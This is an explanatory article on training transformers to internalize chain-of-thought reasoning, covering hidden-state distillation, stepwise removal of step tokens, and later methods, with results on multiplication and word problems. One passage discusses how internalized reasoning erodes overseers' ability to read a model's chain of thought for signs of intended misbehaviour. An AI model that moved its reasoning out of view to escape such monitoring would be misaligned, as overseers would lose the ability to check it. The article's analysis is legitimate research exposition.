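# Training transformers to do chain-of-thought steps internally

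## Reasoning steps written out and reasoning steps done inside the network

Implicit chain-of-thought training is a family of methods for teaching a language model to directly answer questions that it could at first answer only by writing out intermediate steps. The training data includes these steps, but the finished model does not write them out. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad et al., 2023) introduced the term and tested the idea on multi-digit multiplication and grade-school math word problems.

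### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that read and write text in units called tokens. In ordinary prose a token is a word or part of one; in the arithmetic tasks it is usually a single digit or symbol. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes this computation. For an input of K tokens, every layer holds K vectors, one per token, called hidden states. To compute the hidden state at position k, a layer first uses attention, which gathers information from positions 1 to k of the layer below, and then a feedforward module, which works on position k alone. The network converts the top layer's vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next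 token is chosen from that distribution.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. The network adds that token to the end of the input and runs again. GPT-2 Small, which many of the internalization experiments use, has 12 layers and 117 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

Information inside a transformer moves only up, from one layer to the next, and to the right, from earlier positions to later ones. If the top layer works out something that the bottom layer needs for a further step, the model has to write it as a token, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes written reasoning as the transformer's working memory. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026)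 states the limit on a single forward pass in terms of serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. A forward pass does many operations in parallel, but its serial depth is limited, mostly by the number of layers. A longer input adds parallel computation but hardly any serial depth.

Deng and colleagues (2023) say that a model reasons "horizontally" when it writes token after token, and "vertically" when it computes through its layers. Since large models have many layers (GPT-3 has 96), they ask why a model should have to write out every intermediate step when it could perhaps do the same work vertically.

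### Multiplying 12 by 34

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) illustrates the difference with 12 × 34. Long multiplication adds 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. The model handles all numbers lowest digit first, so the question is 2 1 × 4 3, the steps are 8 4 + 0 6 3, and the answer is 8 0 4.

The reversal makes the steps easier to predict because carries run from low digits to high ones, so each digit can be computed from what came before it. In the example, adding 8 4 and 0 6 3 from the left gives 8 + 0 = 8, then 4 + 6 = 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1, then 3 + 1 = 4. In the usual order, the model would have to write the 4 of 408 before working out the carry that turns a 3 into a 4.

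The steps in this example are six tokens long, so writing them takes six forward passes. Once they are written, the model can look them up with attention and has only one small addition left to do. A model that goes straight from 2 1 × 4 3 to 8 0 4 has to hold the 48 and the 360, or something equivalent, in its hidden states.

### Three ways to train the same network

Call the question x, the intermediate steps z and the answer y.

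Training with no chain of thought (no CoT) uses pairs of question and answer. The model learns

P(y | x),

the probability of the answer given the question, and training adjusts the weights to minimize −log P(y | x), which is the same as making the correct answer as probable as possible. For 12 × 34 the model goes from question to answer, and neither 48 nor 360 ever appears in its training data as a step. This is also what people usually mean by standard fine-tuning on such a task.

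Training with explicit chain of thought (explicit CoT) teaches the model to write the steps and then the answer:

P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) P(y | x, z).

The model predicts the steps z from the question, then the answer y from the question and the steps. Training supplies the correct steps and answer. On a new question, the trained model has to generate z itself, and an error in z can make y wrong.

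Implicit chain of thought (implicit CoT) lies between them: the steps z are available during training, but the model does not produce them at test time. Deng and colleagues wrote this in 2023 as

P(y | x) ≈ ∫ P(ẑ | x) P(y | x, ẑ) dẑ,

where ẑ stands for hidden states that take the place of the written steps. The integral is there because hidden states are continuous vectors, and in principle many different ones could lead to the same answer.

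The formula describes the 2023 method well, since there one network predicts a teacher model's hidden states and another answers from them. It fits the 2024 method less closely, because that method deletes the written steps a few tokens at a time during training, and ẑ never exists as a separate object. Once the last step token is gone, the training objective is −log P(y | x), which is the no-CoT objective. The network also has the same size and runs in the same way. Only the starting weights of the last stage differ, because they come from a model that could already do the problem with most of the written steps removed. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small got 0% of 9-digit by 9-digit products right when trained on question-answer pairs alone, and 99% after gradual removal. So the small network can hold weights that solve the problem, but ordinary training did not find them.

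The implicit model skips the reasoning tokens between the question and the answer, but it still needs more than one forward pass. It writes the answer one token at a time, 19 tokens for the product of two 9-digit numbers, and each digit it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

Other papers use "implicit" more broadly. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) covers any multi-step reasoning without a written trace, and *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) uses "implicit chain-of-thought" for replacing steps with special latent tokens. Some of these techniques add token positions or feed hidden states back into the network at answering time, which internalization does not. Filler or pause tokens are tokens with no content, such as a row of dots, placed between question and answer to give the network more positions to compute in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman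 (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers to use them on two algorithmic tasks, at a time when commercial models gained nothing from them. Many frontier models now do gain, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), and so do open-weight models in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026). In continuous-vector reasoning, the model reasons through hidden states instead of text. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, feed the last hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a token, which lengthens the serial chain of computation.

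### Supervision and scratchpad

Deng and colleagues (2024) distinguish two uses of written reasoning steps. During training, the steps supervise the model by showing which intermediate results to compute. During answering, they serve as a scratchpad where the model can store a result and read it again later. The paper's central claim is that hidden states can replace the written scratchpad. Implicit CoT therefore keeps the supervision but drops the written steps when the model answers, so that a model can benefit from steps it will never write.

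Supervising the reasoning steps is valuable because it gives the model a larger training signal. For 12 × 34, a question-answer pair gives the model only three digits to get right, and they don't show the partial products 48 and 360. Writing out the steps adds six tokens, each of which can be right or wrong on its own. For 9-digit by 9-digit multiplication, the steps take 246 tokens and the answer takes 19.

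Comparing explicit CoT with no CoT cannot show whether the supervision or the scratchpad matters more, because explicit CoT provides both and no CoT provides neither. Implicit CoT separates them by providing the supervision without the scratchpad. On multiplication, supervision accounts for nearly all the benefit, at least up to nine digits. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the scratchpad helped at least as much as the supervision. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and it reached 38% with no CoT, 51% with implicit CoT and 68% with explicit CoT. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that, for the task of telling whether a count of ones is odd or even, a transformer can stop writing out the steps without losing the reduction in training examples that they bring.

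Transformers can learn to answer directly without step-by-step supervision, and whether no-CoT training fails depends on the model and the amount of data. GPT-2 Small got 29% on 4 × 4 multiplication and 1% on 5 × 5 after about 800,000 training examples of each. MathGLM, a 2-billion-weight model trained on about 50 million examples, got 90% on 5 × 5 without writing steps. GPT-4, prompted to answer immediately, got 4% on 4 × 4 in the 2024 comparison. In 2026, GPT-5.5 got 98.5% on four-digit multiplication without any filler, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. The two tests used different prompts, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but much of what needed a written chain of thought a few years ago no longer does.

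### Speed, cost and lost legibility

The practical motive for implicit CoT is speed, since every written token requires a forward pass. For a 9 × 9 product, dropping the steps cuts the output from about 265 tokens to 19, and Deng and colleagues measured an 11-fold gain in speed over explicit CoT at comparable accuracy. On word problems in the 2023 experiments, where the steps were sentences and the answer was a token or two, GPT-2 with explicit CoT ran at 8% of the speed of direct answering. Deng and colleagues were also motivated by the more speculative idea that a model free of human conventions might find more efficient ways to reason, but their experiments did not test this.

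They conceded in the same paper that such methods might be harder for people to interpret, and both papers list the loss of readable steps among their limitations. This loss hardly matters for multiplication, because anyone can check the product. It matters more for a model that plans and acts, where an overseer may want to read the reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues argue for such reading partly on the grounds that a transformer has to use written text as its memory on hard enough tasks, and that people can by default understand that text. Internalization changes which tasks are hard enough. As models come to do more complex reasoning in their activations, they note, fewer tasks will require them to write it out.

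### Twelve layers and 246 tokens

The necessity argument and the multiplication result are in tension. When GPT-2 Small writes out 246 step tokens, each token can depend on all the earlier ones and takes another pass through the model's 12 layers. The first digit of the answer can therefore depend on a chain of roughly 3,000 layers (246 × 12 = 2,952). The internalized model produces the same digit after 12. Deng and colleagues note this mismatch as evidence of how much hidden states can do.

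In the 2023 experiments, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small got only 10% on 5 × 5 multiplication under implicit CoT, while the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium got 96%. Deng and colleagues took this as a sign that the method might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations. A year later, the token-removal method brought GPT-2 Small to 95% on the same task, so its earlier low score was due at least in part to the training method.

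None of this removes the limit on how much serial computation a network can do in a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, including certain kinds of planning, have no shallow solution. If each of the 246 tokens really needed the one before it, a 12-layer network should be unable to skip them. Either the written steps contain much less serial work than their number suggests, or the network computes the product in some way other than the steps in its training data.

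## Copying a teacher's hidden states into a model that answers directly

Deng and colleagues' 2023 method starts with a teacher, a model that already solves the task by writing out its steps. As the teacher writes, its hidden states contain what it has worked out so far, so a second model with access to those states might answer without the written steps. The finished system doesn't include the teacher, so it also needs a way to produce the states from the question alone.

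Training runs in three stages. In "mind-reading the teacher", a student network learns to answer from a few of the teacher's hidden states. In "thought emulation", an emulator network learns to predict those states from the question. In "couple and optimize", the emulator's predictions replace the teacher's states, and the emulator and student train together to produce the answer. The teacher, student and emulator have the same number of layers.

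### Which states the student sees

A teacher with L layers that writes T step tokens produces a grid of L × T hidden states. For a 4 × 4 multiplication problem, the steps list the partial products and running sums, and their median length is 47 tokens. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so it produces 12 × 47 = 564 vectors at that length. The emulator can easily predict one vector per layer, so 12 of the 564 must be chosen.

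Deng and colleagues took the diagonal of the grid: an early token at the lowest layer, a later token at each layer above, and the end of the steps at the top. For layer l the chosen token is

t_l = min(⌊1 + Δ(l − 1)⌋, T),

where Δ sets the spacing and the brackets round down. On multiplication the best spacing was (T − 1)/(L − 1), which stretches the diagonal to fit the text. With 12 layers and 47 tokens it is 46/11, or about 4.18. Layer 1 gets token 1, layer 2 gets ⌊5.18⌋ = 5, layer 3 gets ⌊9.36⌋ = 9, and the remaining layers get tokens 13, 17, 21, 26, 30, 34, 38, 42 and 47. With a fixed spacing of 3, the widest they tried, layer 12 would stop at token 34 and the student would see no state from the last 13 tokens. The minimum in the formula matters when the steps are short. With a spacing of 2 and only 20 tokens, layer 11 would land on token 21, so the rule gives it token 20 instead.

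The student reads the question followed by one extra position. At that position, the teacher's vector for each layer replaces the student's hidden state at that layer. Each vector is first normalized, because higher layers tend to have larger vectors, and then passed through a small trainable network. The student is trained to produce the answer while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

In this set-up, the first token after the extra position depends only on the teacher's top vector, because a transformer predicts the next token from the top layer's vector. Later tokens can use the lower vectors through attention. If the answer starts with a separator token, no digit has to be predicted from the top vector alone.

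The diagonal was chosen by experiment. On 4 × 4 multiplication with GPT-2 Small, it gave 100.0% validation accuracy. The first column of the grid, meaning every layer's state at the first step token, gave 29.9%, about the same as the network scored with no CoT (28.7% on the test set). This makes sense because the first step token is always a separator, so the teacher has read the question but none of the steps at that point. Using a single row, meaning one layer's states at several tokens, gave 84.4% for the top row and 57.6% for the bottom row. Deng and colleagues reported this comparison for only one task and one model size.

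### Predicting the states from the question

The emulator reads the question and one extra position. At that position, each layer l outputs a guess ẑ_l at the teacher's vector z_l, and training minimizes the squared error

Σ_l ‖z_l − ẑ_l‖².

The diagonal suits this arrangement because its targets get harder at about the rate the emulator gains layers to compute them. Layer 1 has to match a teacher that has processed one step token, and each further layer has to match the teacher after about four more.

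The emulator also has an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a running memory along a sequence. Between transformer layers, the LSTM processes the vectors predicted so far and passes its output to the next layer. The finished system contains an emulator, a student and the LSTM, so it is larger than a plain GPT-2.

Squared error causes trouble when a problem has more than one valid solution. Deng and colleagues give the example of Asumi, who has 30 books on history and 25 on literature, and ask how many she has in total. One solution writes 30 + 25, another 25 + 30, and the teacher's hidden states differ between them. Call the two states a and b. The emulator has only the question to go on, so it must make the same prediction x in both cases. If the two solutions are equally common in the training data, the expected error is

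½‖a − x‖² + ½‖b − x‖² = ‖x − (a + b)/2‖² + ¼‖a − b‖².

The best prediction is the midpoint (a + b)/2, and training cannot remove the last term. The midpoint belongs to neither solution, but the student learned to answer from states that belong to one or the other.

The remedy is to have the emulator commit to one solution before it predicts a vector. At each layer it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the vector it predicts, f(h_l, c_l), depends both on its own hidden state h_l and on the chosen token c_l. Writing w_l for the token that actually stands at position t_l in the teacher's text, the loss becomes

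Σ_l [ ½‖z_l − f(h_l, c_l)‖² − log P(c_l = w_l) ], with c_l set to w_l during this stage.

Training moves the vector for "30" towards a when the teacher's text starts with 30, and the vector for "25" towards b when it starts with 25, so the two targets no longer blend. The LSTM passes the emulator's choice of token to the next layer. The loss has a second term because a version without it used only a few of the available choices.

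This mixture raised validation accuracy on word problems from 11.2% to 20.2% with GPT-2 Small. It was not needed for multiplication, because the steps follow a fixed procedure and each question has only one correct text.

### Joint training and the loss of readable steps

Once the emulator feeds its vectors to the student, the two models are trained together to make the correct answer more probable. This stage needs only questions and answers, and it no longer forces the emulator's vectors to match the teacher's.

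Picking the most probable token gives no usable gradient, so Deng and colleagues approximated the choice by raising each probability to the power 1/0.05 = 20 and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.9997 and 0.0003, which is almost a hard choice but still lets gradients through. On multiplication, they trained the student and emulator together. On word problems, the combined system overfitted even with 378,000 training examples, so they froze the student and trained only the emulator.

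The joint stage accounts for much of the method's accuracy on word problems. With GPT-2 Medium, it raised validation accuracy to 21.9%, from 9.4% according to the paper's main text or 11.2% according to its appendix. Training the student with the emulator frozen reached only 13.0%. So the emulator does best when it can depart from the teacher's states, and the copied states seem to be more a good starting point than something the student needs. Deng and colleagues did not report the same test on multiplication, where the teacher's steps are unique and the emulator should be able to copy them more closely.

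Because each mixture choice is a vocabulary token, printing the most probable choice at every layer shows this departure as text. With a spacing of 1, layer l's choice corresponds to the l-th step token. For a problem whose correct steps are 4\*2=8, 8\*4=32 and 40-32=8, the emulator's layers gave "4\*2=8 4\*8=32 32- initiated=14" before the joint stage, which is two correct steps and a garbled third. After the joint stage, they gave word fragments such as "rewrite HELPonialrunnerGreek", with no arithmetic.

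All four examples that Deng and colleagues print begin with that same string of fragments, although the questions differ. If that pattern is general, the token choices in the lowest layers no longer carry information about the question, so the continuous part of each vector must carry it. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model's internal process might differ from a human's. The printed tokens are limited evidence for this, because the joint objective gives the token labels no reason to stay meaningful, and they could turn to gibberish while the vectors still encode 8 and 32. A probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity off hidden states, could test whether the vectors still encode those numbers, but the 2023 experiments did not include one. The appendix also reports that answers derived from the printed tokens scored 9.4% before the joint stage and 9% after it, which is hard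 to reconcile with text that no longer contains equations.

### Results on multiplication

The table gives the share of test products that each model got exactly right.

| Model | Layers | 4 × 4, no CoT | 4 × 4, hidden-state distillation | 4 × 4, explicit CoT | 5 × 5, no CoT | 5 × 5, hidden-state distillation | 5 × 5, explicit CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 29% | 97% | 100% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
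| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 76% | 96% | 100% | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 34% | not trained | 100% | 1% | not trained | 99% |

Size alone does not explain the gains. The distilled system has more weights than the no-CoT model in the same row, but GPT-2 Large has more layers than either distilled model and still got 1% on 5 × 5. The comparison controls less well for training time. On 5 × 5, the no-CoT models trained for 40 passes through the data, while the distilled system used 40 passes for the student, 30 for the emulator and 10 for the joint stage, plus the teacher's training.

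The distilled models ran at 67% to 73% of the speed of direct answering on these tasks, compared with 14% to 17% for explicit CoT. The emulator makes them slower than direct answering, but Deng and colleagues note that it could in theory run in parallel with the student.

GPT-2 Small's low score on 5 × 5, which they thought might come from having too few layers, fits the spacing of the copied states along the diagonal. The steps of a 5 × 5 problem have a median length of 75 tokens, so each of the 12 layers has to advance by 74/11, or about 6.7 tokens. GPT-2 Medium has to advance by only 3.2 tokens per layer on the same task, and GPT-2 Small by 4.2 on 4 × 4, so the one failure has the largest jump per layer. The same network later learned the task by gradual token removal, so its 10% score reflects the difficulty of following a 75-token text through 12 copied vectors more than a limit on what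 12 layers can compute.

Accuracy on grade-school word problems stayed at about half that of explicit CoT, and most later work on hidden-state distillation has focused on such problems.

### Later distillation into direct answers

*DART* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also matches hidden states but drops the separate emulator and uses one model as both teacher and student. On one path, the model trains to write the steps and then the answer. On the other, it gets the question, 20 identical filler tokens and the prompt "Answer:", and has to answer at once. An extra loss pulls the second path's hidden state at the last token before the answer, at every layer, towards the first path's state at the same token. In terms of the 2023 grid, this copies a column from after the steps, where the teacher has read all of them, whereas the column that failed in 2023 was at the beginning.

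Jiang and colleagues also adjust the attention weights with a small trainable module, which they can merge into the network afterwards so that the final model is no larger than the original. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the augmented GSM8K data from the 2023 paper. It scored 42.6% with DART, compared with 32.5% with no CoT. Explicit CoT reached 58.8% but took 425 milliseconds per problem, compared with 37 for DART. Without the filler tokens DART scored 36.8%, and without the matching loss 33.7%. The choice of which state to copy still matters a great deal, since accuracy fell to 31.5%, slightly worse than no CoT, when they matched the first answer token instead of the token before it. Jiang and colleagues list matching only a single token as a limitation, since it may miss information held at the step tokens.

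On two other tests, DART's direct answers scored higher than written reasoning. On ProsQA, a logic benchmark, DART got 99.4%, explicit CoT 98.8% and no CoT 94.0%. On commonsense questions, DART got 75.1%, explicit CoT 68.5% and no CoT 65.4%.

Why should one token be enough? Both DART and CODI, a method by Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, rest on an approximation. At the token before the answer, attention adds up contributions from all earlier positions, so the written steps should shift the hidden state by a separate amount:

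h_CoT ≈ h_no-CoT + f(W_V R (W_K R)ᵀ q).

Here R holds the vectors of the step tokens, W_K and W_V are attention weights, q is the vector the last token uses to look up earlier ones, and f is the feedforward module. A student would then only have to learn the shift. The derivation leaves out the softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one. With the softmax, adding step tokens also takes weight away from the question tokens, so the two contributions no longer separate cleanly. The formula also uses the same q with and without the steps, but above the first layer q depends on what the token has already read. The derivation is a reasonable motivation for the loss, but evidence that the loss works has to come from the ablations.

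CODI feeds six continuous vectors back into the network before it answers, so it is not a direct-answering method, but its ablations are still informative about the 2023 design. With GPT-2, matching a fixed teacher trained beforehand gave 27.1% on GSM8K, against 43.7% when one model served as both teacher and student. Accuracy with the fixed teacher rose to 42.2% when the student also practised writing out steps, which the 2023 student never did. In another ablation, accuracy dropped to 31.7% when the teacher's text kept its final step. That step contains the answer, so the teacher can copy it, and its hidden state then holds little of the reasoning behind the number. The equations in the 2023 word-problem data also ended with the answer, so the same leak may have weakened that teacher's states.

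Hidden-state distillation can also leave intermediate results readable. Shen and colleagues projected CODI's continuous vectors onto the vocabulary and looked for the correct intermediate results among the top five tokens. Among problems the model answered correctly, they found these results for 97.1% of one-step problems, 83.9% of two-step problems and 75.0% of three-step problems. One likely reason is that CODI keeps the matching loss on throughout training, while the 2023 method drops it for the joint stage. *LoRi* (2026) also trains a latent reasoner but argues against matching the teacher step by step. It aligns the student with the main directions in which the teacher's states vary over the whole text, so the length of the steps no longer has to fit the number of layers.

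*CritiqueDriveVLM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies hidden-state matching to a driving model that takes camera images as well as text. The teacher was trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning about a traffic scene. The student starts from the original model, before any driving training, and is trained only on questions and answers. A loss pulls the student's hidden state at the marker that opens the answer towards the teacher's hidden state at the marker that closes the reasoning. The student writes 28 tokens on average and responds in 416 milliseconds, down from 3,482. The teacher scored 76.54% on multiple-choice questions, up from 55.54%, and Liu and colleagues call the student's reasoning competitive.

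A student can also be trained to match the teacher's output probabilities instead of its hidden states. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher copy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, the question and its full reasoning, and trained a student copy that saw only the question to produce the same next-token probabilities. The student reached about 92% on GSM8K, up from 86% before training, but it still wrote a worked solution, so it could still calculate in text. On graph colouring, where the student had to colour every point of a network so that no two connected points matched, its output shrank to about 70 tokens and accuracy fell from 29% to 12%.

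These methods all assume that some hidden state would let the model answer directly. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested this without changing any weights. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B write out its reasoning on 25 tasks, then inserted individual hidden states from that text into a run where the model had to answer at once. On average, 17% of the states led to the correct answer. For each question, they then combined the successful and unsuccessful states into one direction and rotated the direct run's last hidden state towards it once, before the model wrote anything. This raised average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning, and the rotated runs used about 19 output tokens per question.

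Sorting the states into successful and unsuccessful ones requires the correct answers, so the 85% does not come from a usable method. With 19 tokens, the model also has room for some short steps. The result does support the idea that a suitable state usually exists, but that state differs from question to question. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over a whole task and used the average for every question, accuracy went back to 46%. A model that answered directly would have to work out the right direction from each question by itself, as Deng and colleagues intended their emulator to do. Mehrafarin and Konstas propose using the directions they collected to train a model to do this.

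## Removing the written steps a few tokens at a time

Hidden-state distillation needed three networks, a teacher, an emulator and a student, to get from written steps to direct answers. In May 2024 Deng and colleagues published a simpler method that needs only one network. It first learns to write out the steps, and further training removes them a few tokens at a time until none remain. They called this stepwise internalization (ICoT-SI), and called the earlier distillation method, from 2023, ICoT-KD, for knowledge distillation.

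### How the training text shrinks

Call the step tokens z₁ to z_m. By training step t, the first s(t) of them have gone, and training minimizes

−log P(y, z_{1+min(s(t), m)}, …, z_m | x).

With s(t) = 0 this is the explicit-CoT loss, and once s(t) reaches m it is the no-CoT loss. In between, the schedule is a straight line rounded down:

s(t) = ⌊Δ · t / T⌋,

where T is the number of training steps in an epoch (one pass through the data) and Δ is the number of tokens to remove per epoch. On multiplication Δ was 8. Deng and colleagues note that the schedule could instead depend on the loss, but they kept the linear version for simplicity.

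For 12 × 34, with digits reversed as before, the text the model learns to write after the question changes like this:

| Tokens removed | Remaining steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

After the first removal, the model has to write the 4 of 48 without having written the 8. The first digit of the answer also gets slightly harder, because it is 8 + 0 and the 8 is no longer in the text. The rest of the text is as easy to write as before. Deng and colleagues compare each stage to context distillation, which trains a model to reproduce, without some helpful text, the output it gave with that text.

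The explicit-CoT phase can be very short. *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, the code repository for the paper, gives a training command for 9 × 9-digit multiplication that starts from ordinary GPT-2 and sets the number of "pretrain epochs" to zero. If that setting means what its name suggests, the model trains on the full written steps for only an eighth of an epoch, about 101,000 problems, before token removal begins.

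### Keeping the training stable

In early experiments the training was unstable, and Deng and colleagues added two fixes.

Deng and colleagues reset the state of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, every time they remove another token. Their optimizer, AdamW, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for every weight and divides each update by the square root of that average. When a model has nearly mastered one stage, its gradients are small and so is the average. Removing a token can make the gradients jump, and the average takes many steps to catch up. If the gradient for one weight goes from 0.01 to 1 and stays there, then with AdamW's usual settings the update to that weight grows to more than six times its normal size within about ten steps. After a reset, AdamW's start-up correction brings the first update back to normal size, however large the gradient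 is.

The second fix, removal smoothing, lets the model practise the next stage before it arrives. The number of tokens to remove becomes s(t) + o, where o is a random whole number with

P(o) ∝ exp(−λo), for o = 0, 1, 2, …

These probabilities add up to 1 when P(o = 0) = 1 − e^(−λ). Deng and colleagues used λ = 4, which gives 98.2% for o = 0, about 1.8% for o = 1 and 0.03% for o = 2. With 808,000 training problems and Δ = 8, each stage covers about 101,000 problems, and roughly 1,850 of them have at least one extra token removed.

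Each removal also shifts the remaining text one position to the left, so the answer keeps starting at a different position. Deng and colleagues tried keeping the original position numbers, as if the removed tokens were still there. This made training more stable, but final performance was similar, so they left it out of the main experiments.

### The cost of a long chain

The step text for a multiplication problem lists one partial product for each digit of the second number, with running totals in brackets. For 3719 × 3349 it reads

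33471 + 148760 (182231) + 1115700 (1297931) + 11157000,

except that every number has its lowest digit first. That makes 46 tokens. The counts for the longer problems are 74 tokens at 5 × 5, 148 at 7 × 7 and 246 at 9 × 9, and all four fit the formula 3N² + N − 6, where N is the number of digits. Deng and colleagues write in their limitations section that the chain grows exponentially with N, but their own data show quadratic growth.

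At 8 tokens per epoch, removing 246 step tokens takes 30.75 epochs. With 808,000 problems per epoch, that is about 25 million training examples, or about 776,000 updates at a batch size of 32. At the same rate, an 11 × 11 problem, with 368 step tokens, needs 46 epochs, and a 20 × 20 problem, with 1,214, needs 152. Larger problems also have longer examples, so each epoch takes more time.

Removing the steps gradually takes much more training than the no-CoT loss seems to require, but not obviously more than hidden-state distillation needed. On 5 × 5, the removal schedule takes a little over 9 epochs, while the 2023 distillation method used 80 to train its student and emulator, in addition to training the teacher.

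### Results up to nine digits

The table gives GPT-2 Small's accuracy on 1,000 test problems per length. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right.

| | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CoT | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden-state distillation (ICoT-KD) | 97% | 10% | not trained | not trained |
| Stepwise internalization (ICoT-SI) | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Explicit CoT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
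| Speed of explicit CoT, as a share of no CoT | 17% | 14% | 12% | 9% |

The internalized model is as fast as the no-CoT model, so on 9 × 9-digit multiplication it is 11 times as fast as explicit CoT. Deng and colleagues measured these speeds on one problem at a time.

They also tested GPT-4 with five worked examples in the prompt. Even when it wrote out its steps, it got 77% on 4 × 4, 44% on 5 × 5, 3% on 7 × 7 and 0% on 9 × 9. GPT-4 had no training on the task, though, so these scores are weak evidence of what a network of its size could learn.

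The accuracies for stepwise internalization do not fall with length, which is odd if longer problems are harder. With 1,000 test problems, a score of 95% has a margin of about ±1.4 points, so the gap between 95% and 99% reflects a real difference between the trained networks. The repository lists 100% for 5 × 5, while the paper reports 95%. The most likely explanation is that accuracy varies slightly between training runs, and that the dips at five and seven digits have little to do with problem length.

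### Four ways to make the method fail

Deng and colleagues tested each part of the recipe on 7 × 7 multiplication by changing one thing at a time and plotting validation accuracy against the number of tokens removed. The full method's accuracy drops to zero at one point and then recovers, but none of the four variants recovers fully.

Without removal smoothing, accuracy falls to zero after about 50 tokens are removed and stays there. This effect is surprisingly large given how rarely smoothing does anything. Without the optimizer reset, accuracy collapses later, at around 100 tokens. Removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 also causes a collapse, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the loss changing faster than the model can adapt. Removing fewer tokens per epoch (a lower Δ) is safer but slower, and they suggest that future schedules could adjust Δ to the loss. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues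 (2026) later found in *Learning through Internalization* that, on small counting tasks, training on a random mix of chain lengths can remove the need for a schedule.

The fourth variant removes tokens from the end of the steps instead of the beginning, and it does much worse than the full method. The 3719 × 3349 example suggests why. The answer is the last running total plus the last product, 1297931 + 11157000. Removing tokens from the beginning deletes 33471 first, but the later total 182231 already includes it, and both numbers needed for the final addition remain for the first 29 of the 46 removals. The model has to do extra work to produce whichever token now comes first, but everything it needs for that is in the question. Removing tokens from the end deletes 11157000 first, which makes the answer harder to compute from the first removal.

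Deng and colleagues have a related explanation, based on where the hidden work can take place. Tokens at the end of the chain depend on the earlier ones, so the model has to do their computation in the few positions between the remaining steps and the answer, but it can spread the computation for the early tokens over the whole input. They only suspect this and did not look inside the network to check it.

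The ablation plot has a single curve for each variant, and a run of the full method can also fail by chance, so one failed run is weak evidence that a missing component caused the failure. The case is strongest for variants that theory also predicts will fail, such as the faster schedule.

### One column of states or the whole input

Hidden-state distillation compresses the teacher's reasoning into one vector per layer at a single position after the question, or 12 vectors in GPT-2 Small. Stepwise internalization doesn't specify which hidden states hold the reasoning, so training can use every position in the input. A 5 × 5 question has 11 tokens, which gives 11 × 12 = 132 hidden states, and a 9 × 9 question has 19 tokens, which gives 228.

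This difference probably explains why the deeper GPT-2 Medium did so much better than GPT-2 Small on 5 × 5 in 2023. A deeper network has more room to copy into when there is one vector per layer. If the whole input is available, 12 layers are enough even for 9 × 9, where the steps are more than three times as long.

The comparison doesn't test that explanation in isolation, because the methods differ in more than the number of positions. Unlike the 2024 model, the 2023 emulator had to imitate a particular set of teacher states. Deng and colleagues also took the ICoT-KD scores from the earlier paper without rerunning the method. Still, the gap at 5 × 5 is large, and stepwise internalization gives a simpler finished system, with no emulator to slow it down.

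### Eleven digits: too small a network or too little training?

The method fails on 11 × 11 multiplication, where GPT-2 Small gets 0% once all the step tokens are removed. Partly internalized models from earlier in the same training are still useful. One got over 70% (the repository lists 74%) while running four times as fast as explicit CoT. Assuming the time to answer depends mostly on the number of tokens written, this speed implies that the model still writes about 70 of the 368 step tokens.

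Two 9 × 9 runs in an appendix cast doubt on Deng and colleagues' claim that such failures come from the model's limited capacity. The runs had identical settings except for their random seeds, the numbers that determine things like the order of the training examples. One run solved the task after the last token was removed and the other did not. The two networks have the same capacity, so the second run must have failed because of training. The appendix presents this as a danger of "aggressive" schedules, but both runs used Δ = 8, the value used for all the main multiplication results. The 99% at nine digits is what a good run achieves, and the paper doesn't report how often runs succeed.

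Related work on arithmetic supports the same conclusion about capacity. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier method that taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps, by mixing shorter and longer problems in the training data. They consider it a drawback that the method is specific to arithmetic, but the resulting network could multiply longer numbers than the network of the same size that failed at 11 digits.

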